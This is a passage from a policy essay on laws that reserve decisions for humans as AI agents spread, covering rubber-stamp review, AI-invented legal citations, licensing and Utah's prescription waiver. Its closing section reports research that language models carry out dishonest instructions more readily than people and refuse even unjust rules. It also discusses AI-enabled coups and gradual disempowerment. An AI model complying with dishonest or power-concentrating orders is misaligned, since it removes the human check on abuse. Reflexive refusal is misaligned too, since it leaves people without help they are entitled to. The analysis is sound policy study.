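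The evidence on officials is less alarming. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave advice from either an algorithm or a human expert to 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. The result also doesn't show that they made good decisions, because people can defer too much to human experts as well.

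Some doctors also seem to keep their own judgment in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot called PreA prepared material for specialists before they saw a patient. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received its help, and did little better than chance. But these doctors still had to examine the patient and write their own notes, so they had more to compare the chatbot's material with than an official who reviews a finished letter about someone she will never meet.

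### Twenty minutes or thirty seconds

Suppose an AI agent prepares 10,000 benefit decisions a month and the law requires an official to make each one. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, so the number of reviewers depends almost entirely on how long each decision takes:

| Time for each decision | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3,333 | 21 |
| 4 minutes | 667 | 4 |
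| 30 seconds | 83 | Half of one |
| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | A fiftieth of one |

An official who has 20 minutes can open the medical file and look for evidence the agent missed, but if she has 30 seconds, she has time only for the agent's summary, which won't mention that evidence.

An agency could cut the time for each review from 20 minutes to 30 seconds without any change in the law. Suppose it starts with 21 reviewers, who agree with the agent 97% of the time. A manager concludes from this that the reviews are mostly a waste of effort and halves the time allowed. Agreement rises to 98%, which seems to prove the manager right. But agreement would also rise if the reviewers had stopped looking, and the manager can't tell from the figure which has happened. After a few more cuts, the experienced reviewers have left and their replacements have only ever read summaries.

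A human still approves every letter, as the law requires. A claimant who suspected that nobody had considered her evidence would struggle to prove it in a US court.

Better AI makes careful human review harder to sustain. If the agent gets one decision in 100 wrong, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each decision will work for an average of 33 hours, most of a working week, between errors. Few people could stay suspicious for that long, and their manager would have trouble justifying the cost.

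### Seconds per denial at Cigna

The 1.2 seconds in the table comes from a real case. Many US states allow only doctors to deny health insurance claims on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.

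A program called PXDX compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It sent the mismatches to the company's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Working full time on nothing else, she would have had just under ten seconds for each.

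Cigna disputes this account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete" and saying the program was created to speed up payments. It also said that PXDX "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The program does seem to be little more than a lookup table, which suggests that rubber-stamping doesn't depend on sophisticated AI. In a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna said in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) that the program directs such claims to medical directors "for their review and sign-off". The parties were still exchanging documents in August 2026, by which time Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

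The law is unsettled on whether such a sign-off satisfies a requirement that a doctor decide. The law firm Reed Smith describes a case in which an insurer argued that its health plan allowed it to use an algorithm during review. The court rejected that reading because the plan required a medical director to make any denial, and it let the members' claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his full medical record and found the test justified. Few patients get that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

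Cigna's doctors also handled harder cases one at a time, with recommendations from nurses. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who checked these recommendations closely. In one file, the nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. In another, a patient who supposedly had a sexually transmitted disease actually had toenail fungus.

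Day was slower than most of her colleagues. Cigna's monthly spreadsheet listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Day understood this as a limit, though Cigna called it an average. In 2020 her managers told her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk being fired. According to Day, other doctors kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial, a habit known as "click and close". Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee. It said it forbids doctors from rubber-stamping a nurse's recommendation and doesn't tie their pay to speed or denials.

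Day's account shows how an employer can discourage review without forbidding it, and replacing the nurses with an AI agent wouldn't remove that pressure. The account isn't evidence of automation bias, because the nurses were human.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is now testing a similar arrangement with AI. Since January 2026, private companies have reviewed requests for more than a dozen procedures in six states, under a pilot called WISeR. A human clinician must review every denial, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to payment, and lose their fee for a case if the patient wins an appeal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs and other problems, and told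 one that its "denial patterns" raised questions.

The letters don't show that patients lost care they needed, or how long the clinicians spend on each denial. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued to obtain the letters, warns that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. The companies in this pilot also have a financial reason to want their clinicians to agree with a denial.

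### Invented citations that lawyers signed

Courts can penalize lawyers for what they sign. In June 2023 a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The story was widely reported, so lawyers had good reason to check their citations after that.

Many lawyers have filed material that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Lee's separate British tracker reached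 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. Use of AI grew enormously over the same years, so the figures don't show that individual lawyers became more careless. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, which leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

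The number of new cases has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI. If he is right, lawyers may be checking AI output no more than before, but it contains fewer fabrications.

The remaining mistakes are harder to see. Hicks cites research which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede a point the client didn't need to give up, or drop a strong argument from an earlier filing. Free software can show whether a cited case exists, but only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice a needless concession. A judge has no particular reason to point it out.

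### Blame for the signer, or a reason to check

On a pessimistic view, requiring a person to sign work that a machine has prepared supplies someone to blame. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argued that a human with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures and so protect the company behind it. For example, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she did bear some of the blame.

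The records from Cigna and the courts support this view only in part. Cigna's doctors had little control over PXDX, but they don't seem to have taken the blame. The lawsuits and government inquiries have targeted the company. The doctors' signatures helped Cigna mainly by letting it describe 300,000 automated refusals as medical decisions. Lawyers do get blamed for invented citations, but they have plenty of control, since they can usually choose their tools and look up a case in a minute.

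On the optimistic view, liability gives the signer a reason to check, and a rough comparison supports this. In Vaquill's count, self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%), but they appear in only about 17% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Lawyers therefore seem to get caught much less often per case, perhaps because they have more to lose, since courts can fine both groups but only lawyers risk their licences. Lawyers also have training and better research tools, and the database includes state courts, so liability may explain only some of the difference.

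Liability isn't enough for everyone, since hundreds of lawyers signed invented citations after the 2023 penalty. The usual consequences may be too mild. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and among the 158 with a monetary amount, the median was $3,000. Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide a mistake instead of fixing it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted to not verifying AI-generated quotations, then filed a corrected brief with the quotation marks removed but the false descriptions of the cases still in place.

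Liability works best when someone else is likely to find the mistake. In court, the other side has a strong reason to look up each citation. But a patient with a $350 bill usually pays it, and a person who loses a benefit may not know that the letter was wrong. This weakens reservations over government decisions, because the person with the most reason to check the official's work is often the least able to do so.

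Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI makes responsibility disappear only when the technology and the institution are badly designed. They want the people who work with AI to be able to check that it functions correctly. The evidence mostly supports them. CORA's users did well when they could see that its sources didn't support its answer, and van Terheyden won when a doctor finally read his record.

But being able to check isn't enough if the employer punishes people for the time it takes. Day could read the files and found errors in them. Cigna measured her speed every month, but by her account nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions.

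## The cost of reservations and how they are loosened

Having a person approve a machine's work costs money even when the person adds very little, as with Cigna's doctors. The cost depends partly on how much work AI agents could otherwise take over.

### How much work is at stake

In October 2026, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published the Agent Delegability Index, which estimates how much of the world's work people could hand to AI agents. They took 18,796 task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each task on four levels. At the lowest level, an agent has no meaningful role. At the next, it assists a person who still does the task. Under partial delegation, the agent completes substantial steps by itself, but a person must do at least one essential step or check the work before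 anyone uses it. Under full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. If the two ratings differed, the index used the lower one.

By one estimate, 35.2% of working time goes to tasks that are at least partly delegable, and only 2.5% goes to tasks that people could hand over completely. The estimate weights tasks by importance, frequency and employment in 146 countries.

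The models also flagged tasks for which the law, a licence or liability requires a human. Weighted by importance and frequency, these tasks made up 44.8% of professionals' work but only 10.8% of clerical work. Clerical workers also have by far the largest share of fully delegable tasks.

Many professional tasks would stay with people even if every licensing law were repealed. In the index, the models flagged about half of professionals' work as depending on personal trust, and about two-thirds as needing systems or places an agent can't normally reach. A task can carry several flags, so the index doesn't show that the law is what keeps this work away from agents.

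The main weakness of the index is that language models did the rating. Using only Haiku's ratings would raise the headline figure from 35.2% to 51.4%. The ratings also depended on the instructions. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under neutral instructions, but 56.8% when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools.

People rated 300 of the tasks as a check, and their ratings mostly agreed with the models'. But of the 50 tasks that people judged fully delegable, the models rated 42 as suitable for only partial delegation. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether someone still needs to check the agent's work. A sign-off reservation settles that question by law, so the index is least reliable on the question that matters most for judging such rules.

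### The case against licensing

Economists studied occupational licensing long before anyone proposed using it to keep out machines. Roughly a quarter of American workers need a licence to do their jobs. A 2015 White House report on the research found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared US states that license an occupation to different degrees. They found that licensing raised wages, reduced employment, and reduced the total value the occupation created for workers and consumers by about 12%. Workers bore most of the loss, because higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training. This finding complicates the claim that professions use licensing to protect their incomes, though people already in an occupation can still gain if only newcomers have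 to pay for the training.

Rules about which tasks nurses may take over from doctors are a closer parallel to AI. Kleiner and three colleagues found in 2016 that strict limits on nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the limits reduced infant deaths.

Many people also go without professional help. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated that low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. About a quarter of all lawsuits in New York's state courts are over debts, and in 70% to 90% of those the defendant never responds and loses by default, according to the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). Many of these suits have no merit. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 of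 the state's residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

These figures don't show that licensing causes the shortage. Many poor people couldn't afford a cheaper unlicensed adviser either, and few therapists of any kind want to move to remote counties. But sometimes the law is clearly the obstacle. John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, collected the signatures of 114 people who wanted free legal advice from him, and New York law forbids him to give it.

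### The case for licensing

Licensing has a better record in some work where mistakes are dangerous. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that maternal deaths fell by 6% to 7% when US states began to require licences for midwives in the early 20th century. Chan and Chen (2022) studied emergency departments of the Department of Veterans Affairs, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer than those treated by doctors and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions in the following month.

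Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge, defended the licensing of lawyers in a March 2026 ruling on Udo-Okon's case, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026). He reasoned that an untrained adviser may cause a client to lose a good defence, and that a dishonest one may ignore a conflict of interest or tell the client to mislead the court. The volunteers who wanted to give legal advice said it would be reliable, but Kaplan answered that a state may regulate everyone who gives such advice without first testing whether a particular group is competent.

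Research on human licensing is an imperfect guide to AI. A licence limits how many people can do a job, whereas one AI system can serve millions. Excluding AI could therefore cost consumers far more than excluding some nurses, but a fault in an approved system could also hurt far more patients than one bad doctor could.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

A waiver leaves a reservation in force for everyone except the company that receives it. Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules to let companies test AI in any industry. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The company's AI now handles requests to renew prescriptions.

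Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore also depends on the FDA's decision not to act.

The AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The plan in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) shrinks the doctor's role in three phases. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If that proves safe, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the last phase, clinicians check only a random sample.

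Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's co-founder said that doctors were in the loop but that "the AI is still doing all the work". He and the state may have different plans for the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the state's letter describes a review after the prescription goes out and mentions sampling only for the third phase.

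Early results give an idea of what the doctors contribute. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these and asked for more information on the rest. After a second doctor's review, only about two still lacked approval. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

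These doctors seem to be reading the cases, since they often disagree with the AI. But they work for Doctronic, the sample is small, and the company has said it can tune the system to approve more. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it knew of no serious safety incident and had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

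Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill is a chance to check for side effects and outdated treatment, and it accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" come before patients' safety.

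The state refused the next day. It said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that it had no financial interest in the result. It also reminded the members that their board is advisory and that they should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected more specifically that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the AI would be safe without them. That seems right, especially for rare mistakes, which a small sample may not contain.

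The doctors' protest had some effect. The state and the board set up a joint working group, and the State of Utah lists changes to the trial that include outside checks of Doctronic's data and the removal of one drug. Meanwhile, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the programme has grown to four AI trials and that two health systems have signed on.

Waivers aren't always easy to get. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that wants agencies to grant more of them, General Motors asked federal regulators in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from rules written for human drivers. The regulators took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without an answer. Utah moved faster partly because its legislature had created an office to grant waivers.

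Texas, Arizona and Delaware have similar programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. The AI would change many times in ten years, so most of the evidence used to justify a waiver that long would be out of date before it expired.

### A licence for the AI

Some legislators would rather let AI qualify for the reserved role. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has drafted a *Clinical AI Services Act* that state legislatures could copy. The draft would license companies to run AI that diagnoses, treats and prescribes, in some cases "without the necessity of human supervision or intervention for each distinct case".

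The company would hold the licence, starting with a restricted trial, and could then move to a full statewide licence. It would need a licensed physician as medical director to oversee its safety procedures, but that physician wouldn't have to see patients. If the AI failed to meet the standard of care, the state could revoke the licence. This answers part of the argument for reserving medicine for humans, because a company would be accountable to patients, but they would still have nobody to ask why they had received a particular treatment.

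The draft says that regulation should protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Clinicians would therefore get only four of the nine seats on the new advisory board. A rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do would need six votes, so the four members chosen for expertise in fields such as technology and ethics could block it by themselves. The clinicians could also block such rules, but those who worry about AI would mostly be trying to pass them.

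The draft would also restrict some AI that is now free to operate. A system that users reasonably rely on for advice in emergencies could need a licence, even if its maker never sold it as a medical product. This might include general chatbots.

Representative David Schweikert reintroduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. The bill would let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system and the state allows it. This would remove a federal obstacle to prescribing by AI, but each state could keep its own restrictions. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

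### Free-speech challenges

Udo-Okon wanted to give his advice through Upsolve, a non-profit that planned to train volunteers to help people fill in New York's one-page form for answering a debt suit. The form has tick boxes for defences such as unconscionability and laches, which few defendants will have heard of. Upsolve argued that the ban on unlicensed legal advice violated the volunteers' right to free speech, and in 2022 a judge stopped the state from enforcing the ban against them.

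The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that in September 2025. It agreed that the rule restricts speech but held that the restriction doesn't depend on the content of the advice, so the state only had to show that the rule serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Kaplan dismissed the case in March 2026. He pointed out that Upsolve may publish its whole training guide, including its advice on when to use each defence, though it can't advise a specific person about their case.

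A chatbot does that when a user describes a lawsuit and asks what to do, so Kaplan's reasoning would help a state that wanted to enforce the rule against an AI company. On 30 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal from the Second Circuit's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). Shapiro writes in *Amicus Brief* that the dispute is back before the Second Circuit, which must decide whether New York has to produce evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that under Kaplan's ruling no possible evidence could show that such a law restricts too much speech.

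The next day, a therapist won a free-speech case against Colorado in the Supreme Court. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned the state's ban on therapy intended to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices held, 8 to 1, that the ban discriminates by viewpoint when a therapist only talks with clients, and they sent the case back for lower courts to apply the strictest test. SCOTUSblog interprets the opinion as a strong sign that the ban will fail.

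Chiles could make it harder for states to control what professionals say. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the ruling to reach beyond conversion therapy, and its *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling drastically shrinks the authority of professions. But reservations mainly control who may speak to a client. The decision, as published by FindLaw, notes that licensing laws "have traditionally addressed qualifications" and haven't dictated a professional's point of view. On that reasoning, a law that requires a licensed human to conduct therapy is legally safer than one that tells the human what to say. An AI company could still challenge the licensing requirement under the test the Second Circuit used for Upsolve.

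### Antitrust limits on licensing boards

Boards made up of practitioners often decide whether outsiders are doing work reserved for their profession. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. When people who weren't dentists began to offer cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it.

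Within months, LegalZoom used the decision in an antitrust suit against North Carolina's bar, and the two sides settled their long dispute that autumn. An AI company could try a similar suit against a bar or medical board that sends threatening letters without clear authority from the state.

Antitrust law is much less useful against a reservation that the legislature itself wrote, because federal antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own acts. An AI company therefore couldn't use it to overturn the Illinois therapy law, which a state department enforces. Utah's medical board gives such a company even less to challenge, since the board can only advise.

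### Federal override of state law

Federal law can override a state reservation. Alexander Sperry wasn't a lawyer, but the US Patent Office had authorised him to represent inventors. Florida's courts ordered him to stop because preparing patent applications counted as practising law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state can't forbid someone to do work that a federal licence permits. Congress could presumably use the same power to let federally approved AI give legal or medical advice in every state.

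Attempts to override state AI laws have been less successful so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force needs a federal statute or a constitutional argument that a judge accepts.

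Even if Congress overrode state AI rules, most reservations might remain in force. ICLE wants Congress to displace state rules on how companies design, train and validate AI models, but to let states keep their general laws. A ban on unlicensed legal practice is a general law, and the Illinois therapy law regulates a service rather than the design of a model. Nevada's law would be more likely to be displaced, because it forbids companies to program AI to do a therapist's work.

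### Disuse

People can also stop going to licensed professionals even if the law doesn't change. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that consumers already rely on AI for therapy, legal services, tax preparation and financial advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. In a survey published in late 2025, McBain and colleagues found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice.

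Most of these conversations are probably about things no licence was meant to cover, such as sleep or a recipe for someone with diabetes. But some users describe their own symptoms and ask what they have. A state could prosecute an unlicensed person who answered such questions for money. States have mostly left general chatbots alone, and the longer they do, the harder it becomes to take away a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

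Laws that reserve advice for humans fall into disuse far more than laws that reserve acts with legal force. A chatbot can tell a patient which drug would help, but a pharmacist won't dispense it without a prescription from someone authorised to write one. It can tell a claimant that she deserves a disability benefit, but only the agency can pay it.

### Government's own reasons to automate

A government that reserves decisions for its own employees has to pay those employees. The director of the federal personnel office said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined. The Social Security Administration planned to shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000.

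A staff cut of about 12% wouldn't by itself force rubber-stamping. If 21 reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 10,000 monthly decisions, losing 12% of the reviewers would still leave more than 17 minutes per decision. The pressure is greater where cuts fall on the experts or the caseload grows at the same time. The agency then has to accept a backlog, speed up the reviews, or ask for permission to stop doing them.

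Federal agencies also use a lot of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to adopt it faster and remove barriers to its use. A year later, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning they can shape decisions with legal or material consequences for people. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those, the Justice Department for 114 and Homeland Security for 55.

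These totals don't show how often a person still decides. The main rule protecting the human role is the requirement in the budget office's policy that humans oversee high-impact AI. An agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can waive that requirement in writing.

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify federal rules that hinder AI, including those based on assumptions about human operation. In its reply, ICLE gave the example of the medical certificate that pilots must carry, a requirement that makes no sense for software. ICLE wants agencies to replace such rules with standards for results, so that an aircraft would have to fly safely whether or not anyone was at the controls.

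This works well where regulators can measure the result, as with keeping a car in its lane. It works less well for decisions about benefits, where people disagree about what a good result is and may want a person to answer for the decision.

About six weeks after the comment period closed, Trump signed the order against state AI laws. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians. Neither step repealed a federal rule that reserves a decision for a human, and it isn't clear how much the inquiry contributed to either.

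### Which reservations have held

No reservation covered so far has simply collapsed, but several now restrict humans more than they restrict AI:

| Reserved work | What has happened | Who can notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking for a client in court | Held | The judge |
| Prescribing drugs | Held, apart from waivers such as Utah's | The pharmacist |
| Certifying food benefits | Mostly held, with federal trials of other staff invited | The federal agency that pays |
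| Denying health claims on medical grounds | Held on paper, though some doctors signed in seconds | The patient, on appeal |
| Therapy | Held against some products sold as therapy, but not against general chatbots | A state investigator |
| One-to-one legal advice | Held against human volunteers, but not so far against general chatbots | Usually nobody |
| Inherently governmental functions | Eroded by contractors, and uncertain for AI | Mostly the agency itself |

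Whether a protection survives depends partly on whether an organised group defends it. When New York's legislature repealed its rule on human review of benefit decisions, it kept and extended the job protections for public employees. Britain loosened its Article 22 ban on automated decisions, which protected the general public rather than a particular profession.

But defenders of reservations don't always win. Utah's doctors could only advise, so the state ignored their call for a suspension. In California, therapists and a health workers' union persuaded almost every legislator to support a ban on AI therapy, but the governor vetoed it. Professional groups seem to have more influence over legislatures than over governors or offices created to promote AI.

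A clear boundary gives a reservation only limited protection. The rule that any denial of a claim must come from a doctor is about as clear as such rules get, yet Cigna's doctors approved denials in batches. A legislature can also change its mind about a clear rule, as Texas's did within months of a ruling against legal software.

Enforcement fits the pattern best, particularly when someone outside the reserved profession has to accept the work before it takes effect. A pharmacist can refuse a prescription, and a judge can refuse to hear an unlicensed advocate. Doctronic therefore needed Utah's permission to renew a prescription for blood pressure pills, while general chatbots answer questions about the same pills without any state's permission. These checks are limited, because the pharmacist can see that a doctor authorised the renewal but not whether the doctor read the file.

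## Whether reserved functions would limit advanced AI agents

Some scholars see a reason to keep people in government posts: a leader who wants to break the law needs other people's help, and AI agents could make that help unnecessary. This reason doesn't depend on how well those people serve the public. If the scholars are right, a law that reserves those posts for people could limit what anyone delegates to advanced AI, however capable it becomes.

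### Officials who can refuse

In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon's White House wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit people on its "enemies list". Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts that the leaders of the Treasury and the IRS refused, although Nixon could have fired them. The blog attributes their refusal to a sense of duty to the law and the IRS's tradition of independence. It argues that growing presidential control over the executive branch is now eroding such protections.

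Officials also have more practical reasons to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and that a later administration may prosecute those who complied. Officials can also tell outsiders about wrongdoing. The public learned about the My Lai massacre, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and secret US surveillance programmes because soldiers, employees or contractors such as Edward Snowden spoke up.

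An AI agent has no career to protect and can't go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, the government's AI agents will be optimised to obey and built to keep secrets. Officials who know this may give these agents the most controversial work.

In *AI and Civil Service Purges*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders compare the civil service to ballast. A president who wants to change how the civil service behaves may have to replace tens of thousands of people, but could change an AI system's instructions almost at once. They warn that someone could redirect an automated welfare programme to favour one group "with a single prompt change".

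Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. They argue that a leader could manage without these people if AI systems loyal to that leader could do their work.

If the law allowed only a person to order an arrest, bring a prosecution or end a benefit, a leader would again need someone willing to do each of those things. This effect is plausible but unproven, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open for research the question of when friction from human decisions is essential to liberty.

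How well a reserved function guards against abuse depends largely on how many people have to agree. Careful review of 10,000 benefit decisions a month takes about 21 people, and a leader who wanted to cut off political opponents would have to persuade or replace many of them. If each review takes 30 seconds, one official can do them all, and the leader needs only that official to comply.

The official also has to know what the order is for. Nixon's officials could refuse the audits because the White House had given them a list of names. An AI agent could pick out many of the same people by their donations or past employers, and the official who signs would see 200 ordinary-looking audits.

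Experiments give some support to the premise that AI agents will carry out instructions that people would refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal instead of telling it exactly what to do. Language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced such compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

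Developers can train models to refuse some requests, but then the developer chooses what they refuse and for whom. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the document doesn't govern the models Anthropic deploys to the US military, where the comparison is most relevant.

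A model can also refuse people it should help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A human clerk who sees that a rule makes no sense in a particular case might choose not to enforce it.

Relying on human staff also limits how much a government can enforce. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that authorities now detect and punish only some offences, and warns that agents could find even the most minor ones. This could end civil disobedience and give enormous power to whoever controls the agents. If a person had to decide each penalty, staff time would still limit enforcement, provided the person spent real time on each one.

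A slower pace would help courts too. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents will act before a judge can stop them. DOGE's staff canceled the humanities grants long before a judge ruled against the cancellations. Reviewing each of the 1,400 grants for 20 minutes would have taken one person nearly 12 weeks instead of three days, which might have given the recipients time to ask a judge to intervene.

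### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence without anyone giving an unlawful order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they can't run without them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out the law, so they have had reason to educate people and give them rights. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

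If AI does most of the work, this dependence ends. Elections could continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

Reservations could slow the process by keeping people in jobs where they learn and use a skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would make AI more likely to take them over. A student has more reason to spend years training as a doctor or a judge if the law guarantees that the job will exist. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study kept their jobs and still found fewer growths when working without AI after they had started using it, so a reservation preserves a skill only if people keep practising it.

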